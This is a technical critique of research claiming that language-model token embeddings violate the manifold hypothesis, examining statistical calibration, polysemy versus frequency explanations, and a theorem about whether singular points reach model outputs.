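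Random error around a constant slope should produce rises about as often as falls, but only 23 of the 195 rejections are rises, which suggests that they aren't due to chance alone. One explanation is that most of the flagged tokens lie near real edges or in ribbon-like regions. Another is that the slope falls gently around nearly every token, as it does in a Gaussian cloud, and random error makes the fall look unusually sharp at a few of them. In that case, the flagged tokens need not have any special geometry.

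Running the same software on 50,257 points drawn from a smooth synthetic cloud would show whether the rejection counts are corrected across the vocabulary. About 50 rejections would mean they are not, and close to zero would mean they are. This calibration should use the code and counts from the published NeurIPS version.

Until someone does this, the Benjamini–Hochberg column gives a cautious shortlist. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. It keeps every result up to that rank. If the published p-values are uncorrected, it keeps 15 of the 195 rejections:

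- GPT-2: "Xan" and "chemist"
- Llemma-7B: "clojure", "agu", "custom", "kW", a Cyrillic token and a fragment of mathematical notation
- Mistral-7B: "CV", "ember" and a Korean character
- Pythia-6.9B: "psychotic", "1990", "tiene" and a fragment of punctuation

If m counts two tests per token, ten remain. Of the 15, only "Xan" shows a rise in slope, so it alone is also evidence against a fibre bundle.

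Even this list relies on p-values as small as 4 × 10⁻⁹, which are valid only if the error model is accurate far into its tail. A simulation can replace the error model, but showing that a result is a one-in-a-million event takes more than a million synthetic tokens, or about 20 vocabularies the size of GPT-2's.

### Distances, copies and rounding

Robinson and colleagues measure ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Many researchers compare embeddings by the angle θ between them instead. For two vectors scaled to length 1,

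|u − v|² = 2(1 − cos θ).

For unit vectors, the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, is half the square of the straight-line distance. Using it as the radius in a log-log plot halves the estimated dimension, so a region of dimension 14 will appear to have dimension 7.

Scaling all vectors to the same length can also remove singular points or create them. If two cones meet tip to tip at the origin, scaling turns them into two separate rings and the singular tip disappears. If a smooth curve in three-dimensional space heads straight away from the origin at one instant, its scaled copy on the sphere stops at that instant and generally has a cusp there. It therefore makes sense to run the test both with and without scaling. If a token is flagged only before scaling, the cause is probably vector length, and the controls in a behavioural experiment would then need vectors of nearly the same length as the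 token's.

Repeated vectors cause a different problem, mostly for agents. Curry and Speranzon recorded 250 runs of 194 steps in each of two versions of their grid game, or 48,500 vectors per version. About 7,600 were distinct in one version and 12,000 in the other. With six copies of each vector on average, the count would rise in steps, and error bars based on 48,500 points would be about two and a half times too narrow. Curry and Speranzon probably used only the distinct vectors, because they attribute a memory failure in the second version to its larger number of tokens, even though both versions produced 48,500 in total.

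The vectors that remain after removing copies are still dependent. Each encodes the current screen and the ten most recent frames, so consecutive vectors share most of their content. A run therefore forms a thread of closely spaced points, and the slope around a point can be near 1 at small radii only because its nearest neighbours come from the same run. At larger radii the ball includes points from other runs and the slope rises, as it would at a point on a real thread that leads into a sheet. Physicists who estimate dimensions from time series have long avoided this by ignoring neighbours close in time. For an agent, one can ignore all neighbours from the same run. For a language model's hidden states, one can take a single position from each document.

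Rounding a model's weights should rarely bend a curve. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can be off by up to 0.4 per cent in each coordinate. These errors largely cancel across thousands of coordinates, so the distance between two typical vectors in 4,096 dimensions changes by only about 0.003 per cent, though that can still reorder close neighbours. Rounding the finished distances to bfloat16 is much worse, because each distance can then be off by up to 0.4 per cent, and at a slope of 389 an increase of 0.18 per cent is enough to double the number of neighbours. One should therefore compute distances in at least 32-bit precision. Heavily compressed models, whose weights may have only four bits each, need a separate check.

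### Where the estimators disagree

Nobody knows the true dimension at each point of a real vocabulary, so we have to measure an estimator's accuracy on spaces with a known shape. Curry and Speranzon tested four estimators on their room with a winding corridor, where the dimension should be 2 in the room and 1 in the corridor. Even with evenly spread points, some estimates were too high in certain regions and others were too low. The volume growth estimates followed the drop from 2 to 1 but were too low near the peaks of the corridor's bends. Curry and Speranzon advise paying attention to changes in the estimated dimension and treating the absolute values with care.

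A simple calculation shows how the local slope at the junction could come out near 2 and so miss it. Suppose that the corridor is a line with 50 points per unit length and that the room has 1,000 points per unit area. A ball of radius r centred on the junction, in the middle of a wall, contains about

50r + 500πr²

points. The first term comes from the corridor and the second from the half-disc inside the room. At very small radii the first term dominates and the slope should be 1. But the two terms are already equal at r ≈ 0.03, where the ball contains about three points. The range that would reveal the corridor holds almost no data, and beyond it the room dominates. Sparse sampling and unequal density, which elsewhere produce false singular points, here conceal a real one.

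Curry and Speranzon also compared three ways of finding special points, on the room with a corridor and on an hourglass whose two halves meet at a point. HADES located the edges and singular points accurately in both. Dimension Induced Clustering, an older method that groups points by their local volume growth, found the room's edge and the hourglass's rim but missed the point where the halves meet. The third method, VGT-dot, groups points by how the slope of their volume growth curve changes across the whole range of radii. It gave a more informative picture of the hourglass but located the singular point only coarsely.

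These results are encouraging for HADES, but both test spaces are densely sampled and have at most two dimensions. To run HADES on the agent's vectors, Curry and Speranzon first had to reduce them from 256 dimensions to 100, and HADES still ran out of memory with 12,000 vectors. They treat the reduction as a random projection. Such a projection typically changes a distance by 5 or 6 per cent relative to the others, which is tolerable in two dimensions but enough to double the number of neighbours in 14 dimensions.

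HADES flagged points at the neck of the agent's hourglass-shaped cloud, and the VGT-dot groups were arranged symmetrically around the same neck. Curry and Speranzon call this strong evidence of stratification. The agreement is some evidence, since HADES uses directions and VGT-dot uses only distances. But clustering always returns the number of groups the researcher requests, three in the first game and two in the second, so it cannot rule out a smooth space. HADES can, but it also flagged points late in the runs, which Curry and Speranzon suggest may be edges. They accept that their claim is weaker for the second game, where HADES could not run.

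### A protocol for real vocabularies

The main control is a synthetic vocabulary that is smooth by construction but otherwise as similar to the real one as possible. The easiest version is a bell-curve cloud with the same covariance, so that its spread matches the real cloud's in every direction. It reproduces the overall thinning of the cloud but none of its clumps. In a better version, each synthetic token is a real token picked at random plus a small random displacement that can point in any direction. These tokens are a sample from a smooth density on flat space, so the synthetic vocabulary has no singular points, but it preserves any clump larger than the displacement.

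If the test rejects as often on the synthetic clouds as on the real vocabulary, its rejections are not evidence of singular points. This control is deliberately strict, because a real joint between a thread and a sheet would still appear in the synthetic clouds as a dense, slightly blurred thread beside a dense sheet, and the test might flag that too. If it did, volume growth could not distinguish a real joint from a blurred one at the available density, and a method that takes account of direction would be needed.

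It is equally important to know how often the test detects real singular points. One can measure this by replacing a few hundred tokens with points from a known shape, such as a five-dimensional sheet joined to a ten-dimensional one, and counting how often the test flags the joint. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50 irregular ones, and the test falsely flags one smooth token in a thousand, or about 50 in total. If the test detects 80 per cent of the irregular tokens, about 40 of the 90 flagged tokens are irregular, but if it detects 20 per cent, only about 10 of 60 are. In the second case, a behavioural effect confined to real singular points would be heavily diluted among the flagged tokens.

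*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) provides a controlled testbed for calibrating geometric estimators in conditions where general-purpose ones are unreliable or hard to use, so researchers do not have to invent all their test spaces. One demonstration tracks the geometry of each layer in a β-VAE, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. For spaces with joints, *A theory of stratification learning* (Aamari and Berenfeld, 2024) studies how accurately any method could recover a mixture of manifolds of different dimensions, and supplies an algorithm. Its guarantees assume independent random draws from the mixture, so they do not carry over directly to a vocabulary, which is a fixed list, or to the steps of a game, which depend on earlier steps.

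Agreement between estimators helps rule out an artefact only if the estimators can fail in different ways. Two methods that both count neighbours will give misleading results in the same dense patch. An estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours is less sensitive to density, because the density has to be constant only over a very short distance. However, two distances provide almost no information about a single token, so one has to pool results from many tokens, which blurs the result for the token being tested. A direction-based method such as HADES is a more independent check, at least in regions of the vocabulary where the estimated dimension is low.

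The last control is to train the model again on the same text and vocabulary, but with different random starting weights. If the test flags 50 of 50,000 tokens in each run, chance alone would give an average overlap of 0.05 tokens. Even two shared tokens would be hard to dismiss as random error, though the same dense cluster could still cause the same artefact in both runs. Successive checkpoints from one run are less informative, because most of the weights carry over from one to the next. A token that is flagged at one checkpoint and not at the next is suspect, but a token may also stay flagged only because the same error persists.

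The four published lists cannot replace this experiment, because the models were trained on different text and, with one exception, use different vocabularies. The only legible word on more than one list is "assumes", which the test flagged in both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Chance could easily produce one match among six pairs of lists.

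## Whether word meaning or token frequency explains the flagged tokens

One proposed explanation for any flagged tokens that survive the checks for artefacts is that many words have several meanings. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) made this argument for an older kind of word vector in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, and Robinson and colleagues extended it to language models. But word frequency, or the way a model splits words into tokens, could produce the same pattern, and neither team's evidence rules these out.

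### Gluing meanings together

In a space where every meaning had its own point and similar meanings lay close together, the two meanings of "mole", a birthmark and a spy, would be far apart. A vocabulary with one vector per word puts both meanings at the same point, so two distant regions touch there. Jakubowski and colleagues call the result a pinched manifold, meaning a manifold with some of its points glued together.

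The glued point is singular because removing it splits its surroundings into separate pieces, as removing the shared tip of two cones would. If k sheets meet only at that point, removing it leaves k pieces, so the number of pieces should equal the number of meanings. Synonyms don't create this kind of singularity, since two words with one meaning can share a vector or lie close together.

This argument may apply only weakly to language models. Jakubowski and colleagues studied models that use one vector for every use of a word, and they expected a smaller effect in models that use context. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that a token's hidden states differ between occurrences. Later layers can therefore separate "mole" the spy from "mole" the birthmark, so the embedding doesn't have to be close to both meanings.

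There is also a mismatch between the argument and the test. Where smooth sheets of dimensions d₁ and d₂ meet at a point, the number of tokens within a small radius r is about

N(r) = a₁r^d₁ + a₂r^d₂,

where a₁ and a₂ depend on how densely each sheet is populated. If the dimensions are equal, the slope of the volume growth curve is constant and the test finds nothing. If they differ, the slope rises from the smaller dimension to the larger. It never falls, however many sheets meet. Of the 195 manifold rejections, 172 show only falls, so a pinch of this kind could explain at most the other 23.

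### A score for ambiguity

Jakubowski and colleagues turned their idea into a score called topological polysemy. For a given word, the procedure is:

1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Find the word's n nearest neighbours, leaving out the word itself.
3. Move the word to the origin and scale the vector from it to each neighbour to length 1, which keeps the neighbour's direction and discards its distance.
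4. Link the closest neighbours first and continue until all of them are connected, recording the distance at which separate groups merge.
5. Add up these distances and halve the total.

The score is a sum of gaps, so it does not directly count pieces. If 50 neighbours formed two tight clusters on opposite sides of a word, only one link would be long, and the score would be about 1. If they lay in 50 perpendicular directions, with no clusters, the score would be about 35. Real scores are much closer to the second case. "Reap", which has two senses, scores 26.7, and "house", which has 14, scores 29.0. The score also rises when neighbours spread over more dimensions, so a high score is not specific evidence of a pinch.

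The team tested the score on data from SemEval-2010, a competition in which programs sorted passages by the sense of a target word. They trained word vectors on its 65 million words of text and compared the scores with two counts of each word's senses. One count came from human labels for the competition's 100 target words, and the other from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words.

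| Neighbours (n) | Correlation with SemEval senses (100 words) | With WordNet senses (62,049 words) | With frequency (127,151 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 | −0.006 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 | −0.013 |

The correlation of 0.424, the highest that Jakubowski and colleagues found, corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variation in sense counts. Because it is based on only 100 words, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.57. The correlation of 0.085 across WordNet corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the variation. They expected a weaker result there because WordNet draws finer distinctions and their training text was small. They also argue that ten neighbours are too few to capture several meanings, but the WordNet correlation is strongest at ten.

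The team controls for frequency in the last column. This supports their case, because frequency can explain the link between score and senses only if it is related to both. But the column covers the whole vocabulary, so it does not show that frequency is unrelated to the score among the 100 target words. If the correlation used raw counts, a few very common words would also dominate it. The team does not report a regression that includes both senses and frequency.

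### The SemEval result

The team used the same idea to build a method for the competition itself. The method clusters a target word's neighbours, treats each cluster as a sense, and assigns each passage to the cluster whose words overlap most with the passage. The competition had 8,915 passages and measured success by F-score and V-measure. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) note in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the F-score tends to be higher with few clusters and the V-measure with many, so Jakubowski and colleagues ranked methods by the product of the two.

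| Method | V-measure | F-score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UoY, the strongest 2010 entry on this ranking | 0.157 | 0.498 | 0.0782 |
| Overlap method, 5,000 neighbours | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.0735 |
| Overlap method, 500 neighbours, number of clusters set by the score | 0.165 | 0.356 | 0.0588 |
| Overlap method, 500 neighbours, always 30 clusters | 0.161 | 0.352 | 0.0567 |
| Arora and colleagues, five clusters | 0.115 | 0.464 | 0.0533 |
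| Baseline: every passage in its own cluster | 0.317 | 0.090 | 0.0285 |
| Baseline: all passages in one cluster | 0.000 | 0.634 | 0.0000 |

This is a good result for a simple method, but it is weak evidence for singular points. The best version uses 5,000 neighbours, or 4 per cent of the vocabulary, whereas a singular point is a feature of the smallest neighbourhoods. With 500 neighbours, the same clustering algorithm reaches a product of only 0.0400. Using the topological score to choose the number of clusters improved the product by about 4 per cent compared with fixing the number at 30. The method shows that a word's neighbours carry information about its senses, but this would be true whether or not the space is pinched.

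### What the flagged tokens are

Robinson and colleagues flagged a mixed set of tokens. GPT-2's list includes whole words such as "playground" and "juvenile", names such as "Vladimir", and fragments such as "uddled" and "rodu". Llemma-7B's list includes programming terms ("grep", "endl") and words from other languages ("porque", "spielte"). Mistral-7B's includes four Chinese characters, and Pythia-6.9B's includes pieces of mathematical notation.

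Robinson and colleagues say that GPT-2's flagged tokens can appear only at the beginning of a word, usually because the token includes the preceding space, but their tables mark 45 of GPT-2's 68 entries this way. The counts for the other models are 23 of 33 for Llemma-7B, 18 of 40 for Mistral-7B and 32 of 54 for Pythia-6.9B. Robinson and colleagues also describe Pythia's flagged tokens as nearly all fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own, but the list includes "reasonable", "chairman", "Hebrew" and "Austria".

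They also observe that flagged tokens often begin a word or are fragments of one, but nearly every token made of letters fits one of these descriptions. The observation would be informative only if the proportion were higher among flagged tokens than in the whole vocabulary. The paper does not give that base rate, though anyone can count it from the published vocabularies. If about two thirds of GPT-2's tokens can only begin a word, then 45 of the 68 flagged tokens is about what we would expect by chance.

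The same problem affects the argument from meaning. Robinson and colleagues point out that "affect" and "monitor", both flagged as fibre bundle violations, can be nouns or verbs. "Wins" can be a noun, a verb, or the start of "winsome". The fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which applies to clothes and to money. On their conference poster, they similarly describe "ly" in Mistral-7B as having several meanings, because it ends adverbs and occurs inside other words.

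Twelve of the 23 fibre bundle violations are whole English words. Eight of these can fill two grammatical roles: "affect", "monitor", "wins", "swat", "Mesh", "Insert", "Malaysian" and "Palestinian". The other four are "laughable", "nuance", "Thankfully" and "donor". If half of comparable unflagged words also had two roles, a random sample of 12 would include eight or more such words about 19 per cent of the time. The real proportion could be higher or lower than half.

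The rule for fragments is even looser, because almost any short string will have several meanings if letters can be added to either end. Some flagged fragments count against ambiguity as the explanation. For example, "carboh" and "ridic" in Pythia-6.9B have few likely continuations besides "carbohydrate" and "ridiculous". The strongest statistical cases do not favour ambiguity either. The 15 rejections that remain after a correction for false discoveries include "kW" and "1990", which are among the least ambiguous tokens, but none of the four examples that Robinson and colleagues discuss.

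### Weighted sums, frequency and fragments

Arora and colleagues offer an account of ambiguous words that requires no pinch. They argue that a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses would have as separate words:

v ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences. They proved this for a simplified model in which a slowly changing topic generates the text, and tested it on standard word vectors. When they merged random pairs of words into artificial homonyms, the new vectors pointed largely in the direction the formula predicted. In a second test, they estimated sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and examples. The cosine between a real word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. For a random vector in 300 dimensions and three random senses, it would be about 0.1.

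Suppose "mole" meant the animal in 70 per cent of its uses and the spy in 30 per cent, and that the two sense vectors were perpendicular and of length 1. The word's vector would then lie 0.42 from the animal sense and 0.99 from the spy sense. It would be in the gap between two regions, which need not touch. Its neighbours could still form two groups, so the topological score could be high. If "mole" were at a pinch instead, words from both regions would come arbitrarily close to it, given a large enough vocabulary. The score does not distinguish these cases because step 3 discards distances.

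A weighted sum also tends to be short. The vector for "mole" in this example has length 0.76, and one with k equally common, perpendicular senses would have length 1/√k. Quemy showed that short vectors can distort GPT-2's dimension estimates, so ambiguous words could be flagged because their vectors are short. However, Arora and colleagues tested older word vectors, and the formula may not hold for a language model's embeddings.

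Frequency is a more general alternative explanation. The linguist George Zipf found in 1945 that common words tend to have more meanings, and *The origins of Zipf's meaning-frequency law* (2018) reports that later work confirmed this in several languages. According to *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019), the number of senses grows roughly as the square root of frequency, so a word 100 times as common has about ten times as many senses.

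Frequency also affects a model's parameters directly. *Adam's Law* (2026) describes evidence that GPT-2's output layer encodes how common each token is, and argues that the model should make larger errors on rare tokens because it has seen few examples of them. Glitch tokens are the extreme case of this. If frequency influences which tokens are flagged, a token's number of senses will correlate with whether it is flagged, even if meaning plays no part.

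Effects of word frequency have been mistaken for effects of meaning before. A law proposed in 2016 stated that words with more senses change meaning faster. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, repeated the analysis on English fiction from 1900 to 1999, then shuffled the text across decades so that no real change of meaning could remain. The regression coefficient for number of senses was 0.43 with the real data and 0.40 with the shuffled data. In the real data, frequency alone explained 67 per cent of the variation, and adding number of senses raised this to only 68 per cent. They concluded that the law was largely an artefact of frequency.

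However, an effect of meaning can remain after controlling for token frequency. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) grouped words by number of senses and measured how similar each word's vectors were across different sentences in BERT, an earlier language model. The groups ranked in much the same order of similarity after the study balanced them for frequency and part of speech. This result is about hidden states, so it doesn't settle the question for embeddings, but it shows that the control is feasible.

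Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, also make word meaning and frequency harder to separate. GPT-2's tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of strings that often occur together, so it usually gives common words their own tokens and splits rare words into pieces. Whether a token is a fragment therefore depends on frequency, and a fragment has no dictionary senses to count.

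Meaning could also matter for reasons other than ambiguity. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimated the local dimension around tokens in a larger version of GPT-2. Tokens with a low dimension tended to have neighbours with more closely related meanings than tokens with a high dimension did. A token near the edge of a group with related meanings could have an unusual growth curve even if it has only one sense.

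### The analysis that would decide

To separate these explanations, a researcher should label every token before looking at the flags. The labels should include the token's number of senses, its frequency in the training text, whether it is a fragment, and whether it can only begin a word. The sense counts should come from a dictionary rather than from clusters in a model's own vectors. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) found that such clusters change when one uses 10,000 examples of a word instead of 1,000, so sense counts based on them can depend on frequency. If human judgement is needed, the judges should see flagged and unflagged tokens mixed together, without knowing which are flagged.

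The next step is to compare each flagged token with several matched controls. The table below shows why matching matters, using invented data for a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens in which common tokens are both flagged more often and more likely to be ambiguous.

| Invented data | Ambiguous tokens | Flagged | Unambiguous tokens | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 8,000 | 32 (0.40%) | 2,000 | 8 (0.40%) |
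| Rare | 2,000 | 2 (0.10%) | 8,000 | 8 (0.10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 34 (0.34%) | 10,000 | 16 (0.16%) |

Overall, ambiguous tokens are flagged about twice as often as unambiguous ones. But within each frequency band the rates are identical, so ambiguity has no effect. With different numbers, the overall comparison could just as easily miss a real effect.

A regression can handle several such factors at once. If p is the probability that a token is flagged, a simple version is

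log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log s + β₂ log f + β₃g,

where s is the number of senses, f is the frequency, and g is 1 for a fragment and 0 otherwise. For fragments, one can set s to 1 so that log s is zero and β₃ absorbs the difference. Vector length and local dimension should be added in a second version, because they may be part of how ambiguity affects the geometry, in which case controlling for them would remove some of a real effect. If β₁ is clearly positive in several models, meaning contributes something that frequency and fragments do not explain. If it is close to zero with a narrow margin of error, the argument from ambiguity fails for these flags.

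The current lists are probably too short and too noisy for a clear answer. Chance alone could account for about 165 of the 195 rejections. If the other 30 were all ambiguous, and half of ordinary tokens were too, only about 58 per cent of the flagged tokens would be ambiguous, against a base rate of 50 per cent, with a sampling error of nearly 4 percentage points. A better outcome measure would be the p-value of every token in the vocabulary, which keeps the information lost by only recording whether each p-value falls below 0.001.

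Even a clear positive result would not establish a pinch, because ambiguous words could be irregular for other reasons. One would also have to examine the neighbours associated with each sense. If both groups are as close to the word as neighbours usually are to unambiguous words in the same regions, that would support a pinch. A wide gap around the word would favour the weighted sum.

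## Whether irregular geometry in the input can reach the output

An irregular token embedding can affect a model's answers only if the irregularity persists through the later layers. Robinson and colleagues argue in two steps that it usually does. First, lengthening the context never permanently removes singular points. Second, for most transformers, the type of network behind all four of their models, the singular points carry over into the output. In the preprint, the first step relies on a false lemma, though a different argument repairs it. The second step is a theorem about an idealised model. Neither step implies that the answers become unstable.

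### Longer sequences

Let T be the idealised space from which the vocabulary comes, and let w be the number of tokens in the context window. A full prompt is a point of Tʷ, the space of all sequences of w points from T.

Suppose T is the disc with a line attached to its rim. The space T² of two-token sequences has dimension 4 near a sequence whose tokens both lie inside the disc, 3 if one lies inside the disc and the other on the line, and 2 if both lie on the line. These regions all meet at the sequence whose tokens are both at the point where the line joins the disc. That sequence is therefore a singular point of T², so adding a second token does not remove the singularity.

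Robinson and colleagues cover every possible T with the lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is a manifold too. With X = Tʷ⁻¹ and Y = T, the lemma implies that if T is not a manifold, Tʷ⁻¹ and Tʷ cannot both be manifolds. At best, every second context length would give a manifold, and adding one more token to the window would bring the singular points back.

The lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space" by shrinking each of infinitely many separate arcs in ordinary three-dimensional space to a point. The result is not a manifold, but Bing proved that its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The preprint's proof misses such cases because it calls the projection from X × Y onto Y a submersion. That term applies only to maps between smooth manifolds, so the proof assumes its own conclusion.

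A simple stratified space, less strange than the dogbone space as a model of a vocabulary, also breaks both the lemma and the claim about context. The Poincaré sphere is a closed three-dimensional manifold that has the same homology (roughly, the same number of holes of each kind) as an ordinary sphere, but contains loops that cannot shrink to a point. Joining every point of it to a single tip gives a four-dimensional cone that is singular only at the tip. By the double suspension theorem, which Robert Edwards and James Cannon proved in the 1970s, the product of this cone with a line is ordinary five-dimensional space. Pairs of points from the cone form a cone over a seven-dimensional sphere, which is ordinary eight-dimensional space. Longer sequences also give manifolds, so if T is this cone, adding a second token removes the singular point and adding more tokens does not bring it back.

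These counterexamples are manifolds only in the topological sense, which allows spikes and creases. Robinson and colleagues test for smooth manifolds, and the argument does hold for those. Suppose Tʷ were a smooth manifold inside the space of all sequences of w vectors. Consider the map that keeps the first token of a sequence and replaces all the others with fixed tokens. This map is smooth, it sends Tʷ into itself, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The image of any such map is a smooth manifold, and here the image is a copy of T. So if T has a singular point in the smooth sense, Tʷ has one for every w. This conclusion is stronger than the original, which left open that Tʷ could be a manifold for every second w. It also covers cusps, which the topological lemma does not.

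This still describes only the inputs. Robinson and colleagues caution in a footnote that Tʷ contains tokens embedded individually, before the model has combined them. Whether context separates the meanings of an ambiguous word depends on what the layers then do to Tʷ, and the layers could smooth out its singular points.

The smooth argument also works near any sequence, so a prompt is a singular point of Tʷ whenever it contains at least one singular token. If all of GPT-2's flagged tokens were singular, about three quarters of random sequences that fill its 1,024-token window would contain one or more. For Mistral-7B, with a window of 4,096, the figure would be over 99 per cent. Real text uses common tokens far more often, so the true shares would differ. If singular inputs always caused instability, nearly all long prompts would be unstable, and we could not use flagged tokens to tell fragile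 prompts from robust ones.

### From sequences to outputs

The second step needs four more symbols:

- ℓ is the number of coordinates in the model's vectors.
- Z is a smooth manifold that contains all of T. Robinson and colleagues call it the bounding manifold.
- d is the dimension of Z.
- m is the number of output tokens that we collect.

Their theorem has two conditions:

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w.

If both hold, a generic transformer topologically embeds Tʷ into the output. A topological embedding is a continuous, one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. It can stretch and bend a space but cannot tear it, glue parts of it together or remove a joint.

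The first condition is easier to understand as mℓ > 2wd. A sequence of w tokens, each able to vary in d directions, can vary in wd directions in total. Each output token supplies up to ℓ independent numbers, so m of them supply up to mℓ. The theorem requires more than twice as many numbers as directions. A loop of string shows why the factor is two. In a plane, the loop can cross itself in a way that no small nudge will undo, but in three dimensions, which is more than twice the loop's single dimension, a small nudge can always separate the strands.

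For GPT-2, ℓ is 768 and w is 1,024. Robinson and colleagues take d to be 389, the median local dimension at smaller radii. Then

2wd/ℓ = 2 × 1,024 × 389 / 768 ≈ 1,037.3,

so m must be at least 1,038. This exceeds the window of 1,024, and the theorem does not apply. For Mistral-7B, ℓ and w are both 4,096 and the median is 48, so

2wd/ℓ = 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96.

Here 97 output tokens are enough, and the theorem applies. The table gives their results for all four models.

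| Model | ℓ | w | d, smaller radii | Output tokens needed | d, larger radii | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 (fails) | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 (fails) | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

The window length w does not affect whether a model passes, because a suitable m exists exactly when 2wd/ℓ < w, which simplifies to 2d < ℓ. GPT-2 fails because 2d is 2 × 389 = 778, slightly more than its ℓ of 768. It would pass if d were 383, and a difference of six dimensions means very little given the doubts about these estimates. If d were 41, the median Quemy obtained after removing short vectors, GPT-2 would need only 110 output tokens.

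The median is also too low a value for d. Z has to contain the whole vocabulary, so d must be at least as large as the highest local dimension anywhere in it, and half the tokens lie above the median. d may have to be even larger, because Z must include every direction at a joint. For example, if three sheets meet at a point at right angles, any smooth manifold that contains them has at least six dimensions. Setting d to 220, Mistral-7B's upper quartile at smaller radii, raises the requirement from 97 output tokens to 441, which still fits in the window. Mistral-7B probably passes, but only if a manifold of at most 2,047 dimensions can contain its entire vocabulary.

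The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so singular points in the input can still reach the output when the conditions are not met. A network with too few output numbers can even create singular points that the input lacked, just as a smooth loop of string can cast a shadow that crosses itself.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The output in this theorem has to be a set of measurements, such as the probability of every possible next token at each of the 97 positions. It cannot be text, because a response of 97 tokens is one item from a finite list, and no continuous one-to-one map exists from a connected, continuous space to such a list. For Mistral-7B, the theorem requires all 4,096 independent numbers at each position, which gives 397,312 numbers, slightly more than the 2wd of 393,216.

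Someone who records less cannot rely on the theorem. If they record only the three highest probabilities at each position, for instance, the condition becomes 2wd < 3m. Since m is at most w, d must be below 1.5, so the whole vocabulary would have to lie on a curve.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem from Robinson, Dey and Kushner's *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025). In that theorem, only the last token of the prompt varies, which makes the condition much easier to satisfy because 2d replaces 2wd. Robinson and colleagues state that the result extends easily to prompts in which every token varies, but they do not write out the extension. In the preprint's proof of the single-token theorem, they also mistakenly claim that the conditions guarantee m ≥ 3, when one of the paper's own experiments satisfies them with m = 1. This gap looks repairable,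 since Whitney's embedding theorem should cover that case.

A more serious problem is that the theorem treats the network as a smooth function f from a window of vectors to one new vector, which then goes back into the window as if it were a token. When a real language model generates text, it instead draws a token and feeds back that token's stored embedding. If the model always picks the most probable token, a small change in the prompt usually leaves the response the same and occasionally switches it to a different one, so the map from prompt to response is neither smooth nor one-to-one. Averaging the probabilities over many random responses would give a smooth function, but not the one in the theorem.

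With only one output token (m = 1), the model feeds nothing back, so this difficulty does not arise. But one output token is enough only if 2wd < ℓ. For Mistral-7B with d = 48, this limits the varying part of the prompt to 42 tokens.

### What "generic" means

Robinson, Dey and Kushner prove their result for "generic" smooth functions, which means that it holds on a residual set, one that contains the intersection of countably many open and dense sets. Every smooth function has members of this set arbitrarily close to it, so exceptions are rare in one sense. But a residual set can have probability zero, and a particular function of interest may well be an exception. For example, the irrational numbers are a residual subset of the real numbers, but every number a computer stores is rational and therefore an exception.

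A transformer of a given size has a finite number of weights, so the functions it can compute form a very thin family within the infinite-dimensional space of all smooth functions. As with computers, the functions that no such transformer can compute are therefore a residual set. A theorem about generic smooth functions could be true even if its conclusion were false for every transformer ever built. Robinson and colleagues refer to "a generic set of transformers", but that would require a theorem about almost all settings of a transformer's weights.

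It should be possible to prove a weaker claim, that almost every setting of the weights gives different prompts different final hidden states. If a network uses only analytic functions, which a power series describes near every point, then the difference between its final hidden states for two prompts is an analytic function of the weights. Unless that difference is zero for every setting of the weights, it is zero only on a set of probability zero. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so if this condition holds for every pair, almost every setting gives all of them different hidden states. This would show only that a finite list of points stays distinct, not that the surrounding space keeps its shape.

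A theorem about almost all weights might not hold for a particular trained model, because training does not choose weights at random. Training favours weights that ignore differences irrelevant to prediction, such as two spellings of the same word. A trained model might give such inputs exactly the same representation, or representations that differ by too little to measure. In the second case the theorem's conclusion would still hold, but it would have no practical consequence.

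### Why a preserved singular point need not make answers unstable

If a trained model did embed Tʷ in its outputs, the embedding would be continuous. We could therefore keep the change in the output as small as we like by making the change in the input small enough, even at a singular point. A model that copied its input vectors to its output would satisfy the theorem's conclusion. It would preserve every cusp, pinch and joint without magnifying the difference between any two inputs.

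The shape of T does not limit how smooth the network is, either, because the network computes a function on the whole vector space. On any bounded region, a smooth function f has a maximum rate of change L, so

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y that a straight line within the region connects. L depends on the network's weights. It could be large near a flagged token, but the token's being singular does not make it large. Nor does the theorem compare one token with another, so it gives no reason to expect that a prompt with a flagged token will do worse than a prompt without one. Robinson and colleagues nevertheless present their prediction of less stable responses as a consequence of their findings.

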